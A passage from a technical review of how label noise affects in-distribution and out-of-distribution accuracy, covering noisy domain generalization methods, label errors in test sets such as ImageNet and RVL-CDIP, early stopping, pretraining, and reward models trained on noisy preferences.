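Their ablation makes this explanation doubtful. Without the phrases, the method still scores 91.7% on SVIRO and 65.1% on OfficeHome. Across five datasets, removing either the phrases or the weights lowers the score by only about one point on average, so most of the lead must come from something else. It may come from predicting with an average of the network's weights over training, which ERM++ also does. Training the projection on noisy labels is also risky, because the extra loss term pulls mislabelled images towards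 the wrong phrase.

*Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* freezes a network already trained on the noisy data and trains a small classifier on its features at each of six depths. The early layers are less likely to fit wrong labels but also less accurate, so a simple average of the classifiers can do worse than the original network. Instead, the paper combines the six classifiers and the original output with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which estimates how often each one confuses each pair of classes and weights its vote accordingly. The method then removes the labels from the images on which the combined vote is least certain and trains the small classifiers again on the labelled and unlabelled images together.

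At 25% uniform noise, the method raises the OOD accuracy of ERM++ from 82.4% to 83.7% on PACS, from 77.6% to 78.7% on VLCS and from 66.3% to 67.5% on OfficeHome. On photographs of skin lesions, with patients' age groups as the domains, accuracy rises from 67.2% to 69.5%. The gains are consistent but small, and on PACS and OfficeHome most of the lead over ERM comes from ERM++ itself, which scores 5.7 and 5.6 points higher than ERM. The method also requires choosing how many images to treat as unlabelled. The experiments set this share to 25%, the true noise rate, which a developer would not normally know.

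### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs besides the noisy training data | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| DL4ND | A domain label for every training example, with classes shared between domains | The spurious feature is the same in every domain, or wrong labels have low loss |
| POTER | Validation examples with class labels and usually group labels, and a suitable pretrained network | The validation set lacks a group that appears at test |
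| Language anchors | Informative class names and a text encoder that understands them | The classes have similar or unfamiliar names |
| Self-ensemble | A trained network and a rough idea of the noise rate | The network's intermediate features are poor |

Domain labels are often already available, since a hospital group usually knows which site produced each scan. Clean group labels take work, but a few dozen may be enough for the reference set. Someone must also have identified the spurious feature first, because the groups depend on it. The language method appears to need the least, but Dai and colleagues chose its settings using labelled images from the test domain, as Qiao and Low did for their baselines.

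### The need for independent tests

Even if high loss has two possible causes, these four methods may not separate them well. The main results for all four come from the papers that introduced them, and none of those papers compares its method with any of the other three.

Differences between laboratories can be as large as the reported gains. Dai and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from Qiao and Low, who reported 71.9% for ERM on VLCS at 25% noise. ERM retrained for the self-ensemble paper in a broadly similar set-up scored 77.4%, above the language method's 76.1%. On PACS and OfficeHome, the self-ensemble paper's ERM++ scores are also slightly higher than the language method's. Model selection differed between the papers, so these results don't prove that the language method is worse, but they show how much an apparent lead can depend on the baseline.

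Jo and colleagues ran GroupDRO, AFR and KNN-RAD themselves for the main noise comparisons, which provides a partial independent test of these older methods. Their results support Qiao and Low's finding that GroupDRO falls close to chance on Waterbirds under heavy noise. KNN-RAD kept some of its advantage under uniform noise, the kind its designers had studied, but failed when the errors were concentrated in minority groups. DL4ND's experiments don't include noise concentrated in minority groups, and POTER's don't include a domain absent from training.

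## How much of the gap comes from errors in the test labels

A wrong label in a test set can raise or lower a model's score. If the ID and OOD test sets contain different label errors, those errors account for part of the gap between the two scores, and the model may be equally good on both kinds of data. The size of that part depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the test data.

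### Errors unrelated to the model's own

Random label errors affect a test score in the same way as a validation score. With two classes, if a fraction η of the labels are wrong, a model with true accuracy a has an observed accuracy of a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η. Suppose the model is 90% accurate on both ID and OOD data, but 2% of the ID test labels and 10% of the OOD test labels are wrong. It scores 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88.4% ID and 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82.0% OOD. The label errors alone produce a level gap of 6.4 points.

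At 90% accuracy, each extra percentage point of label noise lowers measured accuracy by 0.8 points. A 24-point gap would need 30 percentage points more noise in the OOD labels than in the ID labels, so random test errors are an unlikely explanation for the largest gaps. Random errors also leave the expected ranking of models unchanged as long as the noise rate η is below 50%. A developer who knows η can correct for them by computing (observed accuracy − η)/(1 − 2η), which recovers the 90% for both test sets.

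### Errors the model has learned

That correction fails when the model has learned the annotators' mistakes. Sharing a noise rate is not enough for this to happen. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, considered a large network trained on labels with uniform noise at rate ε and tested on labels with the same rate but independent errors. They argue that the network's predictions reproduce the noise, so it errs on a fraction ε of new examples. With c classes, its accuracy on the noisy test labels is

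(1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1)

With ten classes and 20% noise, this gives a measured accuracy of 64.4%, although the network would score 80% on clean labels. The network's mistakes seldom coincide with the mistakes in the test labels, so the score understates its ability.

The result is very different when the errors follow a visible pattern. Suppose, as before, that annotators usually label blurred cats as dogs, in both the training set and the ID test set. Of 1,000 test photographs of cats and dogs, 900 have correct labels and 100 have wrong ones. A model gives the recorded label for 860 of the 900 and for 90 of the 100, so its reported accuracy is 95%. But those 90 answers are wrong, and the model is right on only the 860 and the other 10 mislabelled photographs, so its true accuracy is 87%.

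The score overstates accuracy by η(r − t), where η is the share of test examples that are mislabelled, r is the share of those examples for which the model gives the recorded label, and t is the share for which it gives the true label. Here η is 0.10, r is 0.90 and t is 0.10, so the score is 8 percentage points too high.

A second model that recognises 90 of the 100 blurred cats, and matches the first model on the other 900 photographs, has a reported accuracy of 87% and a true accuracy of 95%. If another team photographs similar animals and labels them correctly, the two models will swap ranks on the new test set. The swap would look like rank reversal under distribution shift, though neither model's ability has changed.

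### Audits of ten test sets

The best-known early audit is by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used models to flag doubtful labels in ten common test sets of images, text and audio, then had five crowd workers judge each flagged example or, in the two largest sets, a sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. For the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the figure was 5.8%.

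Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label, the correction moved NASNet, a large network, from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first.

The originally mislabelled images made up only 2.9% of the usable test set, too few to change the models' overall ranking. Northcutt and colleagues therefore simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once the originally mislabelled images made up 9% of the set. They conclude that smaller models may be the better choice where label errors are common.

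The study's method of selecting images probably exaggerates this effect. It used a ResNet-50 to flag possible errors in the ImageNet labels, and an image counted as correctable only if the workers preferred the class the network suggested. If the ResNet-50 had learned an image's wrong label, that image was therefore unlikely to enter the set, which favours ResNet-50 and similar networks. The study also does not establish whether the larger models learned the errors from the training labels or whether their designers had tuned them on the validation set.

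Flagging also missed many errors. Experts found problems with 16% of the labels in a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of those problems involved images that showed both the labelled object and another one, so the estimate does not mean that nearly 20% of labels are plainly wrong.

### A full check of scanned documents

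A model used to find labelling mistakes will miss those it has learned. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, avoided this by having people check every page in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and memos. The pages come from an archive of litigation against tobacco companies. Seven student volunteers compared each page with written criteria over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every page they rejected or found doubtful.

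They found errors in 10.5% of the labels. About 5.2% of pages fitted none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The errors are far from random. Of the "letter" pages that received a new label, 84% were memos. Most placeholder pages reading "image not available online" are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with a different label.

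The highest published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which would be hard to reach without learning some of these errors. Larson and Leach measured the effect on 1,166 test pages that had received a corrected category. LayoutLMv3, a network that uses the page image, the words and their positions, predicted the old, wrong label for 75.8% of them and the correct one for 15.7%. These pages make up 3.2% of the 36,446 test pages with a usable label, so on that set the old labels overstate its accuracy by 0.032 × (75.8 − 15.7), or 1.9 points. For a simple linear classifier based on word frequencies, the shares are 56.8% and 34.6%, so the old labels overstate its accuracy by 0.7 points.

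Correcting the test labels can change which model looks best. On the original labels, LayoutLMv3 scores 94.8% and a linear classifier that combines word frequencies with image features scores 93.1%. On the corrected test set, LayoutLMv3 scores 94.6% and the linear classifier scores 94.8%. The 0.2-point difference is too small to establish that the linear classifier is better, but the more complex model no longer appears to lead.

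Larson and Leach also tested their models on 1,002 newer pages from other sources, which lets us separate errors in the test labels from errors in the training labels. Each cell below gives ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and, in brackets, the level gap in points.

| Model | Original training and ID test labels | Original training labels, corrected ID test labels | Corrected training and ID test labels |
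|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 / 83.7 (11.1) | 94.6 / 83.7 (10.9) | 97.5 / 97.2 (0.3) |
| LayoutLM, words and positions | 93.4 / 91.0 (2.4) | 94.1 / 91.0 (3.1) | 96.7 / 96.7 (0.0) |
| BERT, words only | 92.3 / 86.6 (5.7) | 93.1 / 86.6 (6.5) | 95.7 / 91.7 (4.0) |
| DiT, image only | 92.8 / 71.2 (21.6) | 93.1 / 71.2 (21.9) | 95.9 / 86.9 (9.0) |
| ResNet-50, image only | 90.9 / 66.6 (24.3) | 91.7 / 66.6 (25.1) | 94.3 / 78.1 (16.2) |

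Correcting only the test labels hardly changes the gap, and slightly widens it for four of the five models. The corrected test set leaves out pages with no single right label, which raises scores, but it also stops counting answers as correct when they repeat labelling mistakes the models learned in training, which lowers scores. Correcting the training labels as well changes the gap much more. On this benchmark, then, the wrong labels widened the gap mainly because the models learned from them.

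That conclusion depends heavily on one category, because almost all of LayoutLMv3's OOD improvement comes from 176 handwritten pages, where its accuracy rose from 16–31% to 93%. The newer pages may also be easier, since four image-and-text models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP scored 36 to 41 points higher on them than on the original test set. A gap near zero on these pages is therefore weak evidence that LayoutLMv3 loses no accuracy under distribution shift.

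The audit also shows how a spurious feature can help a model reproduce label errors. Most pages carry an identification code stamped during the litigation, and the code reflects the page's place in the archive, which correlates with its original label. Erasing the codes lowered the image models' scores by 12 to 18 points on the test pages whose labels were doubtful or impossible to correct, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. Using the codes therefore raises a model's score on an in-distribution test with the original labels, but doesn't help it on documents from anywhere else.

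### Test sets made from models' failures

OOD test sets can have worse labels than ID test sets because of how their makers choose the examples. Some keep only images that earlier classifiers got wrong. A correct prediction counts as wrong when the image is mislabelled, so this selection can raise the share of mislabelled images.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked ImageNet's validation labels against a relabelling in which people marked every noticeable object, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 ordinary classifiers got wrong, the share was 61%. About a fifth of the mislabelled images fall in this group, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A separate relabelling gives higher error rates, 15.7% overall and 69% in the group that all the classifiers got wrong. For 14% of images, the two relabellings disagree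 about whether the original label is right.

The share of wrong labels varies between published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed to classify under any of 324 crops. In the half that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the images have no correct label among those the benchmark accepts. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that an earlier network misclassified and that annotators selected as clear. One annotator working without model predictions found 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. The annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images checked, so the true figure could be much higher, but label errors do not seem to be the main reason for low scores on ImageNet-A.

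The gain in accuracy also depends on how the labels are corrected. Adding the missing correct answers to the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo also removed labels for classes absent from the picture and excluded images with no ImageNet class, accuracy rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under the original labels, some of the model's wrong predictions had counted as correct, as well as some correct ones as wrong.

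Correcting the labels can also change conclusions about robustness. On ImageNet-Hard, the average effective robustness of 22 image-and-text models rose from 3.7 points below the baseline with the original labels to 2.1 points above it with corrected ones. However, many of those corrections came from two AI models. On the half of the benchmark with human corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.

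### The ImageNetV2 dispute

ImageNetV2 was meant to involve almost no distribution shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) repeated the process that had produced the original validation set, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and using crowd workers to choose the valid ones. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The models' ranking hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning on the old test set had produced the high scores. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and showed that a test set made from the easiest candidate images restored the original accuracies almost exactly.

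*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examines why the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who say that an image shows the class in question, but they estimated it from about ten workers per image. Some poor candidate photographs therefore got into ImageNetV2 because they happened to receive favourable votes. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that always land heads. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they can still land tails on the next toss.

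A simple model in the paper gives a sense of the size. If true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates, and n workers judge each image, the selected set is a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) of the intended distribution, and (α + β)/(n + α + β) of the unfiltered candidates

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the set has the quality of the unfiltered pool. More workers reduce this share but never bring it to zero.

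Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new judgements per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although earlier judgements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. Reweighting the new images to match the old ones cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for noise in the 40 judgements reduced it further, to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. They note that differences between workers, which they did not model, might explain some of the rest.

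The two accounts agree that models do worse on images with lower selection frequency. Engstrom and colleagues add that most of the difference in selection frequency was an unintended result of the method, so the drop is little evidence of how models would perform on a faithful copy of ImageNet. Their 8.1-point correction does not measure wrong labels, because an image can also have a low selection frequency when its label is right but the object is hard to recognise.

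Guo's counts allow a partial check on how much wrong labels contribute to the ImageNetV2 drop. All 66 classifiers get the same 7.3% of ImageNetV2 images wrong, against 3.8% in the original set, which adds 3.5 points to each classifier's drop. A human relabelling of ImageNetV2 found that 67% of these shared failures were mislabelled. Mislabelled images that every classifier gets wrong therefore make up about 4.8% of ImageNetV2 and 2.2% of ImageNet, and account for roughly 2.6 of the 3.5 points. This estimate is rough because different people relabelled the two sets under different rules, but it suggests that wrong labels explain a real part of the drop, well short of all of it.

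### Language-model benchmarks

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot answers in which people marked the better one. An automated method flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs, and an AI reviewer judged 191 of those labels wrong. Removing those 191 pairs raised one model's accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.2%. The number of errors is uncertain, since AI reviewers from three providers unanimously judged only 38 labels wrong.

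*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to flag suspect labels. Of the flagged items, 81% are mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) matches 78% of the wrong labels found, while its peers match 38%. It may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. The paper also traces some errors to labels that the benchmark makers copied from older datasets. A benchmark with copied labels can share errors with its source, so a good score on both is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems.

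### Which results are exposed, and what to relabel

Sanyal and colleagues measured their reversal on ColoredMNIST with clean test labels, so test errors can't explain it. Test errors probably don't explain their satellite result either, because the errors they added were random, and random test errors don't reverse rankings. Taori and colleagues used test sets with human-reviewed labels, which reduces the risk of test errors, but crowd workers reviewed ImageNetV2 too. Test errors are more likely to affect the drug-binding and microscopy benchmarks, because their training and test labels come from the same error-prone processes.

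To measure how much of a gap comes from errors in the test labels, a developer should relabel random samples of both the ID and OOD test sets. Checking only the answers marked wrong would remove undeserved penalties but leave undeserved credit. The same annotators should label the two samples mixed together, using written criteria and without seeing the old labels, the source of each example or any model's answer. They should record examples with several valid classes, or none, separately from plain errors. The developer can then score each model on the same examples with the old labels and with the new ones.

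This need not take much work. In the example with a reported accuracy of 95%, relabelling a random sample of 1,000 photographs would estimate the 8-point overstatement to within about 1.9 points, at 95% confidence. The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' study took 67 seconds per label, so two of them would need about 37 hours in total for each test set. A random sample may include only a few images from a rare group, so for worst-group accuracy it is safer to relabel every test example in that group. If ten in a hundred of those labels are wrong, the group's score could shift by up to ten points.

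## Whether more data, early stopping or pretraining removes the harm

Relabelling a test set makes the score more accurate but does not change the model. Relabelling a large training set is usually too expensive, so developers look for cheaper ways to reduce the harm from wrong labels, such as collecting more data, stopping training early or starting from a pretrained network. The evidence conflicts even on whether more data helps.

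### Opposite results on dataset size

In their simulation, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets with noisy labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, whereas both rose with clean labels. At a given noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise (at 20% noise, about 600 in 3,000 examples, against 60 in 300). The number and size of the classifier's nuisance weights also grew faster with dataset size at higher noise rates.

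Qiao and Low trained their simulated classifier on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 noisy examples. More data lowered its error on both the majority and minority groups, and they conclude that collecting data is still one of the best ways to improve generalisation.

| | Sanyal and colleagues | Qiao and Low |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 signal, 299 nuisance | 5 invariant, 5 spurious, 3,000 nuisance |
| Training examples | 300 by default | 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
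| Penalty on the weights | ℓ1, coefficient 0.1 | ℓ2, coefficient 0.0001 |
| Change at test | Each nuisance feature moves by 0.25 on average, against the sign of its weight | The groups count separately, and the nuisance features keep their distribution |

The last row explains most of the conflict. A linear classifier's score on a test example is

score = s + w·x + w·δ

where s comes from the signal or spurious features, w holds the nuisance weights, x holds the example's nuisance features before the shift, and δ is the shift in those features. The term w·x averages zero. If each nuisance feature has standard deviation σ, this term has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In Qiao and Low's test δ is zero, so memorised labels only make the score more variable.

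In Sanyal and colleagues' test, each nuisance feature shifts by an average of c in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. The term w·δ then averages −c‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With k nuisance weights of equal size a, the random variation is σa√k and the systematic error is cak. Quadrupling k therefore doubles the random variation but quadruples the systematic error.

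Suppose more data increases the signal part of the score from ±1 to ±2.4, but also increases the number of nuisance weights, each of size 0.1, from 100 to 400. Let σ be 1 and let each nuisance feature shift by 0.05.

| Training set | Random variation | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, random shift directions | OOD accuracy, shift against the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1 | 84.1% | About 84% | 81.2% |
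| Larger | 2 | 88.5% | About 88% | 78.3% |

The larger training set gives the better classifier unless the shift opposes the weights. Sanyal and colleagues used a much stronger shift than this one. With 100 equal weights, their shift would lower every score by about eight times the random variation, which is why their noisy models had close to 50% OOD accuracy.

### Whether the harm would last with much more data

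The ratio of features to examples also differs between the studies. A linear classifier with d features can usually fit purely random labels for up to about 2d examples, which is about 6,000 in Qiao and Low's simulation. The limit is higher when most labels follow a real pattern, but still far below a million, so the classifier couldn't memorise all the wrong labels over much of the range of example counts they used.

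Their theorem about minimum-norm classifiers assumes more features than examples, so it covers only the smaller training sets, where it also predicts that more data helps. In the earlier example with 25% noise, the spurious classifier had to memorise five more examples than the invariant one, too few to offset its smaller feature weights. Doubling the training set to 2,000 raises the difference to ten, which is enough to offset them.

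Sanyal and colleagues' simulation uses 300 examples and 300 features by default, which is close to the worst case for memorisation. Once examples greatly outnumber features, random errors in the fitted weights shrink roughly as 1/√n, and the systematic term shrinks with them. Qiao and Low also show that with unlimited data and uniform noise at a rate η below 50%, the optimal classifier gives the true class a probability of 1 − η and so still picks it. OOD accuracy in the simulation should therefore recover with enough data. Large neural networks may never reach that point, because developers often enlarge the network along with the dataset.

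The ℓ1 penalty may explain part of the decline. It sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier can use more nuisance features as the training set grows, whereas a classifier with an ℓ2 penalty normally uses them all from the start. If the training loss is summed over examples, as in much standard software, a fixed penalty also becomes weaker relative to the loss as the dataset grows. Sanyal and colleagues found lower OOD accuracy with larger noisy training sets at every penalty strength they tried, but they did not scale the penalty to the number of examples.

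No amount of data helps when the spurious feature predicts the noisy label better than the invariant feature does, as on the original ColoredMNIST.

### An experiment to tell the two cases apart

To test which simulation a real shift resembles, a developer could take a dataset with reliable labels and corrupt 10% of the training labels at random. They would then train two linear classifiers on the same fixed image features, one with the corrupted labels and one with the clean ones. The difference between their weights, Δw, is the effect of the wrong labels. The developer would also measure ν, the average change in features between ID and OOD images of the same class.

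If Δw·ν is small compared with the spread of Δw·x across ID images, the wrong labels mainly add random variation, and more data should help. If Δw·ν is relatively large and lowers the scores for the true class, more noisy data could make OOD accuracy worse. Repeating this comparison at several training set sizes would show whether Δw·ν grows.

The developer should also repeat the label corruption with different random draws. The details that a classifier memorises depend on which labels are wrong, so the sign of their contribution to Δw·ν should vary between draws, while the sign of a spurious feature's contribution should stay the same. Neither paper includes this test.

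### Why early stopping can work

*Noise-Aware Generalization* and many noisy-label methods rely on the observation that wrong labels have little effect early in training. A simple linear model shows why. Let the signal feature be +1 or −1 and match the true class, and let each example's nuisance features form a vector of squared length L, perpendicular to every other example's vector. Every example affects the signal weight, and most push it in the right direction, but the model learns to use each nuisance vector from only one example.

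Under gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, the score for the true class of a mislabelled training example is

(1 − 2η)(1 − e^(−(1 + L/n)t)) − 2(1 − η)(1 − e^(−(L/n)t))

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The left part is the general pattern, and the right part is the memorised error. With 1,000 examples, L = 100 and 20% noise, the values are:

| Training time t | Score for the true class | Prediction |
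|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Correct |
| 3 | 0.16 | Correct |
| 5 | −0.03 | Wrong, matches the recorded label |
| 30 | −0.92 | Wrong, matches the recorded label |

The change comes at about t = 4.7. With 4,000 examples it comes at about t = 19, because each example has a quarter of the influence on the average loss. More data therefore delays memorisation if the developer doesn't also train for longer. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites a proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) that gradient descent with early stopping is also robust to label noise in large neural networks.

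This protection doesn't extend to spurious features. Thousands of photographs may share a green background, so a network can learn to use the background as early as it learns to use the animal's shape. In Bayat and colleagues' model, the network learns the spurious feature first, so stopping early would avoid memorisation but leave it relying on that feature.

### Experiments with early stopping

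The satellite experiment also gave mixed results. Among the models trained on noisy labels, those that had not fitted every label still showed a positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy. However, their OOD accuracy ranged from about 36% to 54%, compared with 40% to 46% for the models that had fitted every label.

Fitting the training data incompletely therefore made ID accuracy useful again for choosing a model, but it did not improve every model's OOD performance. Early stopping was only one of the reasons these models did not fit the data completely.

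Qiao and Low combined early stopping with pretraining and augmentation on Waterbirds+, but ERM still lost about 17 points of worst-group accuracy at 10% noise. The combination didn't remove the harm, though it may have reduced it. They had no matching runs without these measures to test that.

A developer also has to decide when to stop, and the validation loss can be misleading. In Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026)'s analysis, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a two-class model with accuracy a that always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ has a log loss of

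−a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

A checkpoint with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. A later checkpoint with 85% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 0.70, so choosing by loss selects the less accurate one. If 20% of the validation labels are wrong at random, the losses rise to 0.67 and 1.34. The noise widens the gap in favour of the earlier checkpoint, although the later one still has higher expected accuracy.

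Veličković and colleagues followed the checkpoints of a language model learning to predict parity (whether a count is odd or even) and found that distribution shift was a key cause of bad checkpoint choices, though they didn't study label noise. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy avoids the problem of relying on the model's confidence, but it doesn't fix a validation set that rewards a spurious feature.

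### Regularisation and augmentation

A penalty on the weights can also limit memorisation. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, a stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the nuisance weights and raised both ID and OOD accuracy. Reducing those weights to zero took a much stronger penalty with noisy labels than with clean ones. Their ColoredMNIST networks had an ℓ2 penalty, but it was too weak to stop the networks from fitting every wrong label, and the ranking still reversed.

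Qiao and Low's simulation gives a reason to doubt that an ℓ2 penalty helps with spurious features. Once they added noise, the spurious classifier tended to have the smaller norm, so penalising the norm would favour it. Penalties work best when the harm comes from many small nuisance weights, and may have no effect or increase the harm when a single spurious feature can fit most of the labels with a small norm.

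Data augmentation has a similar limit. Cropping or blurring a photograph makes a wrong label harder to memorise because it changes the details that identify the photograph. But an ordinary crop of a cow in a pasture still shows grass. This may partly explain why Mixup did well on the domain-shift photographs but had the lowest score on ColoredMNIST at 25% noise. A developer who knows the spurious feature can choose an augmentation that removes it, such as randomising the colours of the digits.

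### What pretraining can and can't prevent

Qiao and Low think pretraining is a major reason why DG methods had no clear advantage over ERM on real images, because it leaves less time to memorise errors. They acknowledge that they don't have enough evidence to be sure.

Freezing the pretrained features limits memorisation further. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so a two-class linear classifier trained on them could fit random labels for only about 4,000 images. If 100,000 images have label errors that can't be predicted from the features, the classifier can't fit them all. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites theoretical work in which training only the linear classifier beats fine-tuning the whole network when the pretrained features are good and the shift is strong, because fine-tuning distorts those features.

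In Sanyal and colleagues' satellite experiment, pretraining didn't remove the harm when fine-tuning continued for too long. Each run took 9 to 15 hours, and the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy still reversed among the pretrained networks that fitted every noisy label. So pretraining seems to help only if the developer also keeps the network from using its full capacity to memorise.

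A controlled test of pretraining would train the same architecture from random and from pretrained weights on the same noisy labels, then compare the two networks both at equal ID accuracy and after equal numbers of steps. Comparing ColoredMNIST with Waterbirds can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the images, networks and stopping rules also differ.

### Whether the test images are still out-of-distribution

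Pretraining also makes high OOD scores harder to interpret. If a network saw sketches of dogs during pretraining, a test set of dog sketches is out-of-distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test data in this way, and calls for weights that leak less.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested how well exposure to similar images during pretraining predicts accuracy after fine-tuning. They studied networks that start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For each test image in five DomainBed datasets, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images used for pretraining. The similarity between the two images predicted accuracy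 only weakly.

The image's alignment score before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. This score measures how well CLIP matches the image to its label, using the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to zero on some of the images with low alignment and almost perfect on those with high alignment.

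Teterwak and colleagues then split the benchmarks by this score. On well-aligned images, recent DG methods sometimes beat a network trained on the test domain. On poorly aligned images, every method did badly, and CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse than MIRO combined with weight averaging. Fine-tuning seems to have preserved what CLIP learned in pretraining more than it improved generalisation to new domains.

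However the alignment arose, a benchmark full of well-aligned images can make noisy fine-tuning labels look harmless when the network could already classify most of them. Teterwak and colleagues make no claim about how it arose, and these results don't prove that CLIP had seen the test images, because it could have learned a concept from quite different pictures.

Errors in the test labels also complicate the split. The alignment score uses the recorded label, so a dog labelled "horse" will tend to have low alignment. Unless someone removes such images first, the poorly aligned group will contain a larger share of label errors, and a network that gives the true class will be marked wrong on them. Teterwak and colleagues didn't vary the noise in the training labels. Varying it, and checking the test labels in both groups, would show whether noise does more damage where pretraining helps less.

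### Reward models trained on noisy preferences

Reward models raise the same questions for language. Developers train a pretrained language model on pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Training is often short. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one pass over the data for its 8-billion-parameter reward model and two for its smaller ones, which leaves little chance to memorise individual pairs.

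The paper simulates noise by swapping the labels of a fixed share of pairs, chosen at random. It presents this as a model of noisy, subjective or contradictory annotation, but uniform swaps imitate subjective disagreement poorly because they reverse obvious choices as often as close ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the more realistic Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If two answers have true rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that the label favours A is

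1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The label favours the worse answer 45% of the time when the two rewards differ by 0.2, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. In the experiment, 33.6% of 300,000 labels disagreed with the noiseless ones, yet the results still followed the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise requires more comparisons. This supports collecting more data when most errors are between answers with similar rewards, but the experiment isolates the effect of noise and doesn't address distribution shift.

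Noisy-label methods can help reward models on data similar to their training data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flipped training labels in three preference datasets and measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each model explained. Models with ordinary training explained 8.7% on HelpSteer, 39.5% on UltraFeedback and 64.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF. CCR, an existing noisy-label method, raised these figures to 16.6%, 42.4% and 70.7%. These gains don't guarantee better judgements on a different dataset.

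Two other papers test reward models beyond the source of their training pairs. *APLOT* (2025) trained on 20,000 pairs with 20% label noise and tested on Unified Feedback, HHH Alignment and MT Bench. It reports that its method, which adapts the required score difference to each pair, judged answers more accurately than a standard reward model.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B for five passes on HelpSteer2, with some labels replaced by random ones, and tested it on two separate benchmarks.

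| Share of training labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Chance is 50% on both benchmarks, according to the paper. Pretraining alone therefore didn't teach the model which answers people prefer, but half the original labels were enough to get well above chance. A random label is often correct, so 50% noise reverses fewer than half the pairs, or about a quarter if ties are rare.

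The damage also varied by topic. Scores on RewardBench's safety questions stayed between 74.3% and 89.5% in every condition except fully random labels. The paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal. The model may also have learned much of the distinction during pretraining, in which case it would need fewer correct labels to apply it.

These results show that reward models tested on new benchmarks can tolerate a good deal of random noise in their training labels. They don't show how noise affects the level gap or the ranking of models. To find out, researchers would need to train many reward models at each noise rate and compare their accuracy on clean held-out pairs and on a shifted set.

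### When the shift causes the label errors

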